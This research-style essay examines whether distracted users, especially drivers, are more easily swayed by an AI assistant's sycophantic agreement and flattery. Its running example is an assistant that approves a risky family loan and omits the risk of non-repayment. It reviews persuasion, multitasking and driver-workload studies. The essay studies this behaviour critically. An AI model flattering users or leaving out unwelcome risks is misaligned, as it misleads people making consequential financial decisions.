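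In 1984, Petty and Cacioppo tested the effect of added reasons more directly by varying the number and quality of the arguments people received. According to Simply Psychology, participants with little at stake were more persuaded when they received more arguments, almost regardless of quality. Extra weak arguments did not help persuade those with a lot at stake. If distraction has the same effect as indifference, the number of reasons alone might reassure a busy driver. But the driver, unlike the participants who were swayed by the number of arguments, has a lot at stake and may save the decision for later because they know they can't think about it properly on the road.

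A simple sum combines thought disruption with the effect of cues. It is only an illustration, not a formula from Petty and Cacioppo:

shift in opinion = cue effect + a × (favourable thoughts − unfavourable thoughts)

The variable *a* is the share of their usual thinking that a person still does while distracted. It is 1 for an attentive person and might be 0.5 for a driver. The cue effect covers whatever persuades without much thought, such as the assistant's simple approval.

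Suppose that a neutral reply gives no such cue and leads an attentive person to think of two points for the loan and two against it. The thoughts cancel out, with or without distraction, and the neutral reply produces no shift. Suppose also that the agreeable reply has a cue effect of 1. The effect of agreement then depends on what the reply makes people think, as these invented figures show:

| Thoughts after the agreeable reply | Effect on attentive users | Effect on distracted users | Interaction effect |
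|---|---|---|---|
| 1 favourable, 3 unfavourable | 1 − 2 = −1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | +1 |
| 3 favourable, 1 unfavourable | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 1 = 2 | −1 |

Distraction makes the assistant's agreement more persuasive when its reasons are poor enough to provoke objections, and less persuasive when they mostly evoke approval. Even in the second case, agreement still moves the distracted driver toward the loan.

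If distraction doubled the cue effect from 1 to 2, the interaction effect in the first case would become +2, so distraction would strengthen agreement bias. In the second case it would become 0, because the stronger cue would exactly offset the lost favourable thoughts.

The effect of distraction depends as much on the neutral reply as on the agreeable one. Suppose the neutral reply raised the question of repayment and so led an attentive person to think of one point for the loan and three against. If the agreeable reply evoked equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable thoughts, distraction would still shrink the difference between the two replies. Poor reasons in the agreeable reply therefore favour a positive interaction effect only if they evoke a less favourable balance of thoughts than the neutral reply does. The tuition experiments compared only weak and strong messages, with no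 neutral one, so they cannot show whether this condition holds.

The elaboration likelihood model also implies that views formed without much scrutiny are less durable and less likely to guide behaviour. A driver who liked the idea of the loan while on the motorway might change their mind later, but that would help little if they had already asked the assistant to transfer the money.

### Reasons that provoke no objections

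Distraction may not help an agreeable assistant as it helped the weak message in the tuition-cut experiment, even though both support what listeners want. Students objected to that message because it named costs they would not welcome, such as bus fares. An assistant that sides with the driver would be more likely to leave such costs out. If its reasons provoke no objections, there are none for distraction to suppress.

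The labels "weak" and "strong" can refer to either an argument's valence or its strength. In *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken connect valence with how desirable a claimed effect is, and strength with how probable it is. An argument can therefore be weak because it promises something people do not want or something that probably won't happen. An experiment in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* suggests that earlier tests of the model had mixed the two properties.

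The bus fares are a problem of valence, but the assistant's reasons for the family loan are not weak in either sense. The relative would probably save on bank fees, and the driver would be glad of that. But the reasons leave out the risk of losing the money. To object, the driver has to think of that risk unprompted, which may take more thought than reacting to an unwelcome cost that the assistant has just named.

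Some evidence suggests that attentive users raise few objections to agreeable replies. Rathje, Ye and colleagues found that people regarded sycophantic chatbots as unbiased, and players in Batista and Griffiths's number game seemed to accept the examples without question. However, some of Sun and Wang's participants thought an assistant that agreed with them and complimented them was disingenuous. They doubted the assistant rather than its arguments, but distraction might suppress that doubt too.

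Distraction could still increase the effect of agreement even when the added reasons provoke no objections. An attentive driver might think of the repayment problem unaided, while a distracted driver might need the assistant to raise it. Only a neutral reply would do so, not an agreeable one, so the choice of reply could matter more to the distracted driver, provided that the driver took in the warning. The simple sum leaves this out because it treats all thoughts alike, whether the reply supplied them or the driver thought of them.

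This possibility requires attentive people to think of the missing risks by themselves, and distracted people to notice those risks when a neutral reply mentions them. An experiment could measure both. If attentive people don't think of the risks either, as the number game suggests can happen, distraction has no protection to remove. If distracted people miss the warning, the neutral reply loses its advantage.

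An experiment would also need a way to identify poor reasons that does not depend on the result. Researchers in this tradition have often chosen "strong" arguments by testing which ones evoke favourable thoughts in people who consider them carefully, so it is unsurprising that careful thinkers prefer them. Simply Psychology describes a similar circularity in how researchers measure scrutiny. When argument quality affects people, researchers often infer that they thought hard, but hard thinking is supposed to explain that effect.

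A paper in *ISSA Proceedings 2002* discusses an alternative by Schellens and Verhoeven, who sort arguments into types and attach questions to each. For an argument that infers a cause from its supposed effect, for example, one question is whether there is reason to doubt that the effect occurred. Researchers could use such questions to assess the reasons for the loan before anyone heard them. They could then ask attentive participants to list their thoughts, to see whether reasons judged weak this way provoke objections.

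### Whether agreement needs a second route

The prediction that cues gain influence under distraction is based on the idea that people process cues differently from arguments. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, dispute this. In their "unimodel", cues and arguments are both evidence from which people draw conclusions. Someone who believes experts are usually right can reason from a speaker's credentials to a conclusion, just as they can from a fact in the message. In this model, the influence of either kind of evidence depends on how much effort it takes to use and how relevant it seems.

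On this view, earlier experiments didn't separate the type of evidence from how hard it was to process. Kruglanski and Thompson examined 13 prominent studies, and in all of them the cue looked easier to process than the arguments. The cue came before the arguments in nine studies and alongside them in four. Participants with little at stake may have relied on the speaker's expertise simply because a short statement at the beginning described it.

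Kruglanski and Thompson had a different objection to the 1976 distraction experiments. The experiments varied the quality of arguments but not any cue, so they showed that distraction interferes with arguments but not that it doesn't interfere with cues.

To test this, Kruglanski and Thompson gave students a proposal for compulsory final exams from an educator who was either an expert on university curricula or a specialist in physical education for young children. Some students had to rehearse a nine-digit number while they read. In one experiment, students read either a one-page résumé of the educator or a summary of about 50 words. The table shows average support for the exams on a scale from −4 to 4.

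| Description of the educator | Second task | Not an expert | Expert | Effect of expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | None | −0.52 | 0.57 | +1.09 |
| Short | Rehearsing a number | −0.78 | 1.08 | +1.86 |
| Long | None | −1.05 | 0.81 | +1.86 |
| Long | Rehearsing a number | 0.65 | −0.43 | −1.08 |

While students rehearsed a number, expertise still made the educator more persuasive if the description of the educator was short, but this advantage disappeared if it was long. The unimodel predicts this because a long résumé takes effort to interpret, even though it describes the speaker and contains no argument about exams.

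The last row is harder to explain. Distracted students who read the long résumé supported the exams less when the source was the expert, whereas we would expect roughly equal support under the unimodel. An earlier experiment with only long résumés showed a similar reversal, but it was too small to be statistically reliable. With roughly 16 students in each group, the size of these effects is very uncertain.

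An assistant's approval is usually even easier to process than the 50-word summary. "That sounds like a good idea" is short, comes first and makes the assistant's opinion fairly clear. Both theories therefore imply that a distracted driver would notice the approval and could be influenced by it. But distraction would not necessarily make it more influential. The short description had a larger effect among distracted students (1.86 against 1.09), but the difference was far from statistically significant. If approval influenced distracted and attentive drivers equally, it would add nothing to the interaction effect.

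The theories differ more over short arguments. In another experiment, Kruglanski and Thompson gave 174 students two one-sentence arguments for the exams, followed by a letter with six longer ones. They varied the quality of each set separately. Among students who thought the exams were ten years away, strong opening arguments raised average support from 0.93 to 2.20, while the quality of the letter made almost no difference. Among those who expected the exams the next year, only the quality of the letter affected support.

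The brief arguments worked the way cues had in earlier studies. If distraction works like low motivation here, a distracted driver might respond to the quality of the assistant's first short reason but not to the quality of a long explanation that followed. A sound opening reason would then remain persuasive, whereas the simplest prediction is that distraction weakens all good arguments. A brief warning could also reach the driver, as long as the assistant did not leave it until the end.

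Familiar wording may have a similar advantage. Kruglanski and Thompson cite a 1997 study by Howard, which found that familiar sayings such as "don't put all your eggs in one basket" persuaded distracted people more than literal statements with the same meaning did. "Family comes first" might therefore be more likely to persuade someone on a busy road to make the loan than a careful explanation of why relatives should help each other. A familiar saying about lending to family could equally discourage it.

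Some of the influence of agreement may depend on thinking, and distraction would reduce that influence. In the experiments with long résumés, information about the educator affected opinions partly by changing what students thought about the exams, including arguments that the letter had not mentioned. An approving assistant might likewise lead an attentive driver to think of more reasons to help. Kruglanski and Thompson mention the psychologist Abraham Tesser's proposal that thinking about an issue can make people's attitudes toward it more extreme. For someone who already favours the loan, a conversation with an agreeable assistant might therefore be more persuasive at a quiet time than in traffic.

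Confidence could work in the same direction. Simply Psychology describes a 2003 experiment in which Briñol and Petty asked people to nod or shake their heads while listening to a message, supposedly to test headphones. Nodding made strong arguments more persuasive and weak arguments less so, apparently because it increased people's confidence in whatever they were thinking. If an assistant's approval has a similar effect, it would strengthen the driver's own favourable thoughts, and a busy driver would have fewer of them. The experiment did not involve an assistant, and approval of a plan is not the same as a physical movement, so this is only a possibility.

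### How well the link between scrutiny and argument quality replicates

These predictions depend on strong arguments having a greater advantage over weak ones among people who think hard about a message. Cacioppo, Petty and Morris demonstrated this in a well-known 1983 study. They asked students who scored in the top or bottom third on need for cognition, a measure of how much people enjoy thinking, to read strong or weak arguments for compulsory final exams. Both groups tended to find the strong arguments more compelling, but the difference was larger among the high scorers. This interaction accounted for 17% of the variation in ratings left unexplained by the other factors in the analysis.

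*Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016) repeated the test with 2,365 students at 20 universities and colleges. Students again rated strong arguments higher than weak ones, but the difference was far smaller than in the original study. Need for cognition had almost no effect on this difference (p = 0.72, meaning that chance alone would often produce a larger effect).

Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues measured need for cognition with only six questions, which gave less reliable scores than the original scale. They considered this unlikely to explain the whole failure, given the number of participants. They also repeated the analysis with only the top and bottom thirds of scorers, as in 1983, and still found no interaction. Their strong and weak arguments may also have differed too little to produce the interaction, but it was no larger at universities where argument quality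 mattered more. If anything, it tended to be smaller there.

Petty and Cacioppo responded by pointing out possible limitations of the replication. Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017) then compared the Many Labs procedure with a revised one and found the original pattern only with the revised one. This suggested that the replication had missed the pattern because of its procedure.

*Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* (Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues, 2017) repeated that comparison at nine sites with 1,219 people. The revised procedure again produced the interaction, but it was much smaller than in 1983, explaining about 2.4% of the otherwise unexplained variation instead of 17%. The researchers could not confirm that the revised procedure worked better than the Many Labs one (p = 0.135), but they still recommended using it, with large samples, in future studies.

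A broader review is more favourable to the model. According to Simply Psychology, a 2015 meta-analysis by Carpenter combined 134 effects from studies that varied argument quality and how closely people processed the message. Strong arguments had a larger advantage over weak ones when people processed messages closely, as the model predicts. The advantage was smaller in studies that measured opinions before and after the message, as an experiment on AI advice might well do. Combining studies cannot correct for weaknesses they share, such as a reliance on students and invented campus policies.

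The meta-analysis and the nine-site study suggest that scrutiny increases the importance of argument quality, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The 1983 result looks much too large to use in planning a new experiment, and the 1976 distraction results may also overstate the effect because the groups were small. If the true effect of distraction on weak and strong arguments is closer to the nine-site figure, a study of drivers would need far more people than Petty, Wells and Brock tested.

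However, the replications varied people's inclination to think, whereas distraction limits their opportunity to do so. Someone who dislikes mental effort can still think hard when their savings are at stake, while a driver who enjoys thinking may be unable to do much of it at a difficult junction. Distraction could therefore have a larger effect than a difference in need for cognition, or a smaller one if the second task is easy and leaves the driver time to attend to the assistant. The Many Labs experiment also measured how good people thought the arguments were, not whether they would act on them. A distracted driver might rate the assistant's reasons as mediocre and still lend the money because the assistant had approved.

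## Multitasking and driving

Researchers can distract people in a controlled way by having them rehearse a nine-digit number or note flashes on a screen, but people talking to an assistant are more likely to be watching television, answering messages or driving. Communication researchers largely agree that media multitasking, the use of two or more media at the same time, makes people take in less of a message, but they disagree about whether it makes the message more persuasive. Studies of drivers measure cognitive load carefully, but they mostly examine safety rather than what drivers come to believe.

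In *Does Multitasking Increase or Decrease Persuasion?*, Jeong and Hwang (2012) tested whether the laboratory effect also occurs during multitasking. Some participants gave a persuasive message their full attention. Others did another task at the same time, with the message as either their main or secondary task. The multitaskers understood less of the message and produced fewer objections to it. They also felt they had understood less, so a driver in the same position might ask the assistant to repeat its reply.

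Jeong and Hwang expected people to be easier to persuade when they thought of fewer objections. Segijn, Voorveld and Smit (2016) point out in *The Underlying Mechanisms of Multiscreening Effects* that Jeong and Hwang did not test this.

### Two kinds of interference

Two tasks can interfere with each other by competing for a person's limited general attention (capacity interference) or for the same sense or channel, such as vision (structural interference). A driver who reads the assistant's reply on a dashboard screen faces both kinds, because they have to look at and think about the road and the text.

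Tasks that share a channel can interfere with each other. *Hey! Pay Attention! Drivers Find Multitasking Tough When Using Touchscreens, Says Study* (Frank, 2026) describes a University of Washington experiment with 16 experienced drivers in a simulator. Drivers weaved 41.9% more when they used a touchscreen, and driving made them at least 58% slower at using it. A spoken reply leaves the eyes and hands free, so it should compete with driving mainly for general attention. But other speech, such as a passenger's voice or navigation instructions, can still cause structural interference with the reply.

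Jeong and Hwang later ran two experiments to separate structural interference from capacity interference. In the first, structural interference reduced both comprehension and counterarguing, while capacity interference did not. In the second, structural interference had effects even when the other task did not involve language. Segijn and colleagues reported that people produced fewer objections when they combined a visual medium with another visual medium or an audiovisual one than when they combined it with a purely audio one.

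Segijn and colleagues argue instead that capacity interference from any kind of media multitasking should reduce counterarguing, because counterarguing takes careful thought. They expect multitasking to impair later brand recognition mainly when both tasks are visual.

The disagreement leads to different predictions about the driver with the savings plan. If only structural interference suppresses objections, a driver alone in a quiet car should be able to question the assistant's reasons almost as well as at home. If capacity interference is enough, the driver might hear every word and still have too little attention left to think of objections.

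The experiments favour the first prediction, but perhaps only when the second task is easy. Someone reading with the radio on can let their attention drift from either. A driver joining a motorway has to keep attending to the road, which may take so much general attention that capacity interference starts to matter.

### What the meta-analyses found

*Media Multitasking Effects on Cognitive vs. Attitudinal Outcomes* (Jeong and Hwang, 2016) is a meta-analysis of 49 studies. Multitasking worsened cognitive outcomes, such as comprehension and memory, but improved attitudinal ones, such as how much people liked a message or accepted its conclusion. This would be expected if multitasking suppressed people's objections to a message more than it kept them from understanding its point.

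The cognitive losses were greater when people had less control over the media, when the two tasks were unrelated, and when the tasks were physically far apart. A conversation about a family loan is unrelated to driving, so the driver might miss a lot of it. But the driver has more control over an assistant than over a radio advertisement, because they can tell the assistant to stop or repeat itself.

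*Mobile multitasking in learning* (2025), a meta-analysis, found that phone distraction lowered immediate recall by 0.65 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.81). This means that about three-quarters of undistracted learners remember more than the average distracted learner. But people usually look at their phones, so this figure probably includes a good deal of structural interference and may be too high for a driver who is only listening.

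The gain in persuasion is less certain. *A Meta-Analysis into Multiscreening and Advertising Effectiveness* (2019) covered studies of multiscreening, in which people use another screen while watching television. Multiscreening again worsened cognitive outcomes, but it had no overall effect on affective outcomes, such as how much people like an advertisement or brand. Attention, enjoyment and resistance to the message helped explain its effects on memory and persuasion.

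The two meta-analyses may have reached different results because they covered different activities. People can't look closely at two screens at once, so multiscreening may make them miss more of a message than multitasking in general does. Missing more of the message could cancel out the persuasive effect of raising fewer objections to it. This is only a guess, since the meta-analyses also differ in other ways, including the kinds of message they covered.

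A later literature review, *Media Multitasking*, says both meta-analyses suggest that multitasking affects cognitive and attitudinal outcomes in different directions. This overstates their similarity, because the 2019 analysis found no overall gain in attitudes. More usefully, the review explains that single studies disagree because results depend on how closely the two tasks are related, how well an advertisement fits the programme around it, and what kind of appeal the advertisement makes. In one experiment, people with two screens remembered brands as well as people with one if they had enough spare mental capacity. An average effect of zero may therefore combine cases in which multitasking helped an advertiser with cases in which it did harm.

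These studies mostly compare how distracted and undistracted people respond to the same message, rather than how they respond to an agreeable reply and a neutral one. Even a clear average gain would therefore not settle the question about agreement bias.

### Recognition and objections pull in opposite directions

The experiment by Segijn and colleagues shows that multitasking can change how people respond even when there is no overall effect. They had 182 students use media in a room furnished like a living room. One group watched television while using a programme guide on a tablet. Another watched television first and used the tablet afterwards, and two smaller groups each used only one of the devices. The television commercials included one for SodaStream, a brand few people in a Dutch pretest knew, and the programme guide carried a SodaStream banner.

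| | Both at once | One after the other | Television only | Tablet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of recognising the brand afterwards | 24% | 58% | 73% | 40% |
| Reasons listed for not buying the product | 1.22 | 1.91 | 1.67 | 1.40 |
| Attitude to the brand (1 to 7) | 3.92 | 4.42 | 4.70 | 3.66 |

The researchers estimated how much each change affected people's attitude to the brand. To measure recognition without relying on what people could consciously recall, they showed a logo that gradually emerged from visual noise and timed how long people took to identify it. People who had used both screens at once took 1.89 seconds longer than the rest. Each extra second went with an attitude that was 0.12 points lower, so the effect through recognition was:

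1.89 × (−0.12) ≈ −0.23

The same people listed 0.58 fewer objections, and each missing objection went with an attitude that was 0.25 points higher:

0.58 × 0.25 ≈ +0.14

When the researchers put both paths into one model, poorer recognition hurt the brand (−0.24) more than the loss of objections helped it (+0.14). Average attitudes to the brand did not differ significantly between the four groups, so a researcher who measured only attitudes might have concluded that the second screen made no difference.

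For intention to buy the product, the path through fewer objections was again positive (+0.18), while the path through the logo test was close to zero. Fewer objections evidently did not guarantee more persuasion overall, since the people who had used both screens still had the lowest average intention to buy, although the difference was not significant.

The evidence that using two screens at once raised brand ratings by reducing objections is also weaker than it appears from the arithmetic. Participants rated the brand before they listed reasons not to buy it, so some may have listed fewer because they already liked it. The only group that listed significantly more objections than the two-screen group used the devices in turn and had twice as long with them, so some of its extra objections may have come from the additional time.

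Both paths would probably work differently for the savings loan. An advertiser needs people to remember an unfamiliar brand, but the driver already knows the plan and won't forget it after missing part of the reply. Poor recognition might therefore reduce persuasion less. Suppressing objections might also increase persuasion less, since an agreeable reply gives the driver less to object to than an advertisement for an unfamiliar machine. The results do not show which effect would shrink more.

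Participants also do not always pay the level of attention that researchers assign. In *What's Real About Fake News?*, Lynch (2021) had half of 186 online participants use other media while reading real and false news posts, and told the other half only to read. What participants chose to do, such as talking to a spouse or texting a friend, appeared to be a better indicator of how they processed the posts than their assigned task. People who text during an experiment may differ in other ways from those who do not, so this is not good evidence that texting caused the difference, but it does show why researchers need to measure attention as well as assign it.

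### Measuring a driver's load

One way to measure a driver's mental load is to record how well they stay in the lane, how steadily they keep their speed, and how quickly they brake. Driving performance is what matters for safety, but it is an incomplete guide to load. A driver who slows down and leaves a larger gap may drive well while a conversation takes up most of their spare attention.

The detection response task measures that spare attention more directly. Every few seconds, the driver sees a small light or feels a brief vibration and presses a button as soon as they notice it. Slower responses and missed signals indicate a higher load. The signals come often enough to compare different parts of a conversation, but a reliable comparison requires averaging many responses.

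Researchers can also ask drivers to rate their workload using the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that covers mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well people think they performed. It can detect strain that does not show up in a person's driving. But people usually complete it after a task, so one rating may cover both a quiet stretch of road and a difficult junction.

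A spoken exchange can affect the driver after it ends. Researchers can measure how long the effect lasts by continuing the detection response task until response times return to normal. A delay could have very different implications for persuasion depending on its cause. A driver who responds slowly ten seconds after the assistant's reply may be working out what the traffic did in the meantime, or may be wondering whether the relative can repay the loan.

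That ambiguity affects measurements during the conversation too. Examining the assistant's three reasons takes effort, so a driver who does it should respond more slowly to the signals than one who listens passively. A high load could therefore mean that the driver is thinking hard about the loan, and a low load could mean that they have stopped listening. Load measures show how much attention is left over, but researchers also need to know what the driver did with the rest. They could combine the detection response task with questions about the reply and ask drivers to list their thoughts.

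### Conversations with an AI system on the road

*Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent* (Monk, Ayala and Yu, 2026) tested Google's Gemini Live, an assistant that holds spoken conversations. Thirty-two drivers used it on real roads for single questions and longer exchanges. The researchers gave the drivers the detection response task, tracked their eyes and asked them to rate their workload.

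For comparison, the researchers also had the drivers do tasks with a known level of demand. The easy task was following visual turn-by-turn directions, and the hard one was the operation span task, in which people solve simple sums while holding other items in memory. Talking to Gemini Live produced a load between the two, similar to that of a hands-free phone call. In an exploratory analysis, the load stayed about the same as long conversations went on.

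The researchers conclude that this kind of voice assistant is about as demanding as a hands-free call, which they consider low-risk, and that the results support its safe use in cars. The study had 32 drivers, so it could have missed a small difference between the assistant and a phone call. Still, there is no sign that talking to a language model is unusually demanding.

A moderate load does not show whether drivers are easier to persuade. People discuss money and family matters on hands-free calls, so drivers can presumably follow a conversation about a loan and think about it to some extent. But the study measured the demands of talking while driving, not how carefully drivers judged what they heard. A driver can keep a conversation safe by giving most of their attention to the road and very little to the assistant's reasons, so the result is more reassuring about safety than about the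 driver's savings.

A constant load over a long conversation is also hard to interpret. Drivers may have scrutinized the tenth reply as closely as the first, or they may have grown used to the assistant and shifted the freed attention to the traffic, leaving their total load unchanged.

### Why driving is different from a second screen

A driver has to put the road first, so the assistant usually gets whatever attention is left. Someone with a television and a tablet can safely choose which to focus on. Using an assistant while driving therefore most closely resembles the condition in Jeong and Hwang's 2012 experiment in which the message was the less important of two tasks.

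The attention a driver has left for the assistant also changes from second to second. Suppose one driver half-listens to a whole 20-second reply, while another listens closely for ten seconds and then hears nothing because a lorry pulls out. Both gave the reply the same attention on average. But the first might remember the gist of all three reasons without having examined any, while the second might have thought carefully about the bank fees and never heard the other two.

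In the second driver's case, the order of the points matters. Suppose that every point in favour of the loan moves the driver one unit toward it, and every point against it moves them one unit away. The agreeable reply gives four points in favour. The neutral reply gives two on each side, and the driver hears either the whole of a reply or only the first half. These figures are invented:

| What the driver hears | Agreeable reply | Neutral reply, warnings last | Neutral reply, warnings first |
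|---|---|---|---|
| All four points | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| The first two points | +2 | +2 | −2 |

If the warnings come last, a driver who stops listening halfway hears only encouragement from either assistant, so the effect of agreement falls from 4 units to 0, an interaction effect of −4. If the warnings come first, the effect of agreement is 4 units whether or not the driver hears the end, so the interaction effect is 0. The distracted driver is no worse at judging arguments in either case.

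Drivers may also be more likely to miss the end of a reply than its beginning, because they can choose a calm moment to ask a question but cannot predict how traffic will change while the assistant answers. If so, they would be more likely to miss a warning at the end of an agreeable reply than the approval that usually opens it.

Heavier traffic could increase the effect of the assistant's agreement up to a point and then reduce it, because drivers are unlikely to be persuaded by words they miss. On a moderately busy road, a driver might hear the assistant's reasons but have trouble questioning them. At a difficult junction, they might hear only "That sounds like a good idea", or nothing at all. An experiment that compared only an empty road with a very busy one could miss the conditions in which the effect is greatest.

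### Persuading drivers to put down the phone

One experiment used a language model to try to persuade drivers. *Driver Assistant* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied Level 3 automated driving, in which the car drives itself in some conditions but the driver must take over when alerted. Drivers can use their phones in the meantime, and the researchers wanted to keep them from becoming too absorbed to respond.

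Before building the assistant, the researchers interviewed 20 drivers about what kind of persuasion they would accept. The drivers disliked frequent interruptions. The researchers drew four principles from the interviews: keep the message short, give direct and reliable advice without issuing commands, avoid dwelling on bad consequences, and talk the way people do in everyday conversation.

Those principles suit a reminder to look up, but the third would be a poor rule for financial advice. An assistant that avoided mentioning bad consequences would not ask what happens if the relative cannot repay the loan. Drivers might well prefer such an assistant, and its short, pleasant approval would be easy to take in on a busy road. Designing a voice assistant for drivers' comfort could therefore produce some of the omissions that make an agreeable reply misleading.

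The assistant used OpenAI's GPT-4. It received information about the road and where the driver was looking, decided whether to step in, and wrote a message. It also encouraged good behaviour, and a cartoon character on the dashboard looked tense when the driver lost focus and cheerful when they paid attention. For comparison, each participant also drove with ordinary spoken alerts, such as "Construction zone approaching", which played at set points regardless of what the driver was doing.

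Forty people drove in a simulator, and the analysis covered 36 of them. Participants could read social media posts, type a message on the car's screen, fetch something from the back seat or drink water. With each system, they drove for 20 minutes through four sections of road with different levels of risk. The table shows the average number of these secondary tasks in each section.

| Risk on the road | Ordinary alerts | Persuasive assistant |
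|---|---|---|
| None | 6.31 | 4.51 |
| Low | 5.46 | 3.66 |
| Medium | 5.20 | 3.80 |
| High | 1.66 | 3.11 |

Across the four sections, the average total fell from about 18.6 tasks to 15.1. In heavy evening traffic with poor visibility, however, drivers did nearly twice as many tasks with the persuasive assistant as with the alerts. Xiang and colleagues describe the drivers' behaviour as more evenly balanced across levels of risk. But an increase on the most dangerous section could reduce safety more than a decrease on an empty road improves it.

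The researchers also concluded that the assistant reduced cognitive load, because drivers' pupils changed less in size. This evidence is weak, since they reported larger changes with the assistant in high-risk conditions. Pupils also respond to light as well as mental effort, and the high-risk section took place in the evening, so its brightness differed from that of the other sections.

The experiment does not isolate persuasion either. The assistant differed from the alerts in its wording, its timing, its use of information about the driver and its cartoon character, and any of these could have changed what people did. The paper does not report varying the order of the two systems. If everyone used the alerts first, some of the decline might be due to boredom with tasks they had already been doing for 20 minutes.

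More importantly for agreement bias, the assistant usually asked drivers to stop something they had chosen to do, whereas an agreeable assistant would have told them they could safely finish typing. The researchers did not vary the quality of the assistant's arguments or compare the same message under high and low load. They measured behaviour in the car, not beliefs about anything outside it. The study therefore shows that drivers may change their behaviour when a language model intervenes, but not whether inattention made them easier to influence.

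### Automation complacency and agreement

One possible explanation for the increase in secondary tasks on the riskiest road is that drivers relied on the assistant to judge when they needed to pay attention. With the alerts, they cut back sharply on these tasks in heavy traffic, apparently using their own judgement as well as the system's. The assistant tracked their eyes and spoke up when they were distracted, which may have made their own judgement seem less necessary. The experiment did not test this explanation.

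Researchers who study people working with machines call such behaviour automation complacency, which means checking an automated system too little, usually because it has worked well so far. It tends to be worse when people have several things to do. Someone busy with other tasks may focus on those, assume the system is still right, and miss mistakes they might have caught if watching it were their only job. This can be a sensible way to divide attention if the system rarely fails, but it leaves people vulnerable when it does.

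Accepting a recommendation is different from having one's own view confirmed. A driver who asks about a loan has little time to think and might accept the assistant's opinion as they accept its directions, but this may not apply when the assistant only agrees with what the driver already believes.

When a navigation system tells a driver to leave the motorway, it makes a decision for the driver, who may end up somewhere they would never have chosen if they do not check it. The driver with the savings plan has already made a decision, and the assistant approves it. Accepting that approval unchecked may lead them to do exactly what they would have done without asking. The approval changes the outcome only if it hurries the driver or prevents second thoughts.

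The two kinds of advice also differ in how much they tell the driver. A navigation system works out a route without knowing which one the driver hopes to hear. An agreeable assistant's answer depends partly on what the driver has just told it. Suppose that half of all such loan plans are sound. A good independent adviser approves 90% of the sound plans and 10% of the unsound ones, so a plan that wins its approval has a 90% chance of being sound:

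0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.90

An agreeable assistant might approve 95% of the sound plans and 85% of the unsound ones. Its approval then raises the chance only from 50% to about 53%:

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.85) ≈ 0.53

A driver who treated the second assistant like the first would be far too confident, but an attentive driver could make the same mistake. Distraction would increase the effect of agreement here only if it made drivers less likely to notice or remember that the assistant approves of almost everything.

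A driver who follows bad directions usually finds out within minutes, while a bad loan may take years to go wrong. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, feedback taught people to distrust a bad adviser, but with a loan it would probably come too late. If the same assistant gives the directions and also approves of the loan, its good record with directions might even make its financial opinions seem more reliable. A busy driver would have little opportunity to consider that accurate directions are no evidence of good judgment about lending to a relative.

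## Flattery and suspicion under mental load

A busy driver might accept praise that they would question at a quieter time. If the assistant says that lending the money is generous and shows good judgement, the driver could ask whether the praise is true and why the assistant would give it. Some experiments on flattery suggest that both questions take effort, so distracted people may not ask them. But experiments with warnings about AI make it doubtful that suspicion does much to protect even attentive people from being swayed by an assistant that agrees with them.

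### Comparing praise with one's own view

In *The Fleeting Gleam of Praise* (1990), Swann, Hixon, Stein-Seroussi and Gilbert had people choose between two conversation partners, one who had evaluated them favourably and one who had evaluated them unfavourably. Some participants had to rehearse a phone number while they chose. *The Saboteur Within* (Ashokkumar and Swann, 2020) reports that these participants picked the favourable evaluator whatever they thought of themselves. Undistracted participants tended to pick the evaluator whose view of them matched their own, so those with a low opinion of themselves tended to pick the unfavourable one. Making people choose quickly had the same effect as having them rehearse a phone number.

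The researchers explained this as a two-step process. People first notice whether a remark is favourable, which takes almost no effort, and they like it if it is. If they have attention to spare, they then recall how they see themselves and check whether the remark fits. In a 1992 study, people thought aloud while choosing between evaluators. Those with negative self-views were often drawn to the favourable evaluation at first, then became wary of it. One liked how it sounded but thought the critic "seems to know more about me".

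Hixon and Swann (1993) looked more closely at the effortful step in *When Does Introspection Bear Fruit?* They recruited 46 women with either a very high or a very low opinion of their own sociability. Each read two evaluations of herself, supposedly by trainee psychologists. In one, her ratings for qualities such as likability averaged 8.33 out of 10, and in the other they averaged 5. The women had either 10 or 45 seconds to read both evaluations, then rated the accuracy of each on a scale from −5 to 5.

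| Self-view | Reading time | Favourable evaluation | Unfavourable evaluation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 10 seconds | 2.18 | −0.91 | 3.09 |
| Negative | 45 seconds | 2.25 | 1.17 | 1.08 |
| Positive | 10 seconds | 3.50 | 0.17 | 3.33 |
| Positive | 45 seconds | 3.36 | −0.64 | 4.00 |

Women with negative self-views found the praise about equally accurate however long they had to read it, but they took the criticism more seriously when they had more time. With the loan, a distracted driver might likewise believe the assistant's praise no more than an attentive driver would, but find it easier to dismiss a neutral assistant's doubts. However, in a later experiment in which women considered what kind of person they were, they rated the praise as less accurate when they had more time (from 2.73 to 1.11), as well as rating the criticism as more accurate (from 0.73 to 2.11).

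Another of Hixon and Swann's experiments used a second task, which is closer to a conversation in traffic than ten seconds of reading is. Forty-five women with low opinions of themselves rated themselves on five qualities, some while remembering an eight-digit number. The ratings of those remembering the number matched a friend's ratings of them less closely (an average correlation of 0.43, against 0.71 without the number). Relative to the friend's ratings, they also rated their social skills and artistic talent more generously, but not their intelligence, athletic ability or looks. Hixon and Swann suspected that people find it easier to flatter themselves where there are no test scores or trophies to contradict them. Good judgement about lending to relatives is also hard to check before the loan is due.

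These results apply less well to a driver who already likes the plan. The phone number and the short reading time mattered when praise clashed with how people saw themselves. Among women with positive self-views, reading time made no reliable difference. If the driver thinks the loan is a good idea, the assistant's approval matches their own opinion, so being too busy to compare the two would change little.

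Distraction could matter more for a driver who wants to help but knows that they have lent money unwisely before. At home they might reject the claim that they have good judgement about money, but on a busy road they might simply enjoy hearing it. The experiments therefore give more reason to expect distraction to make praise more persuasive to people who doubt themselves than to make agreement more persuasive to people who don't.

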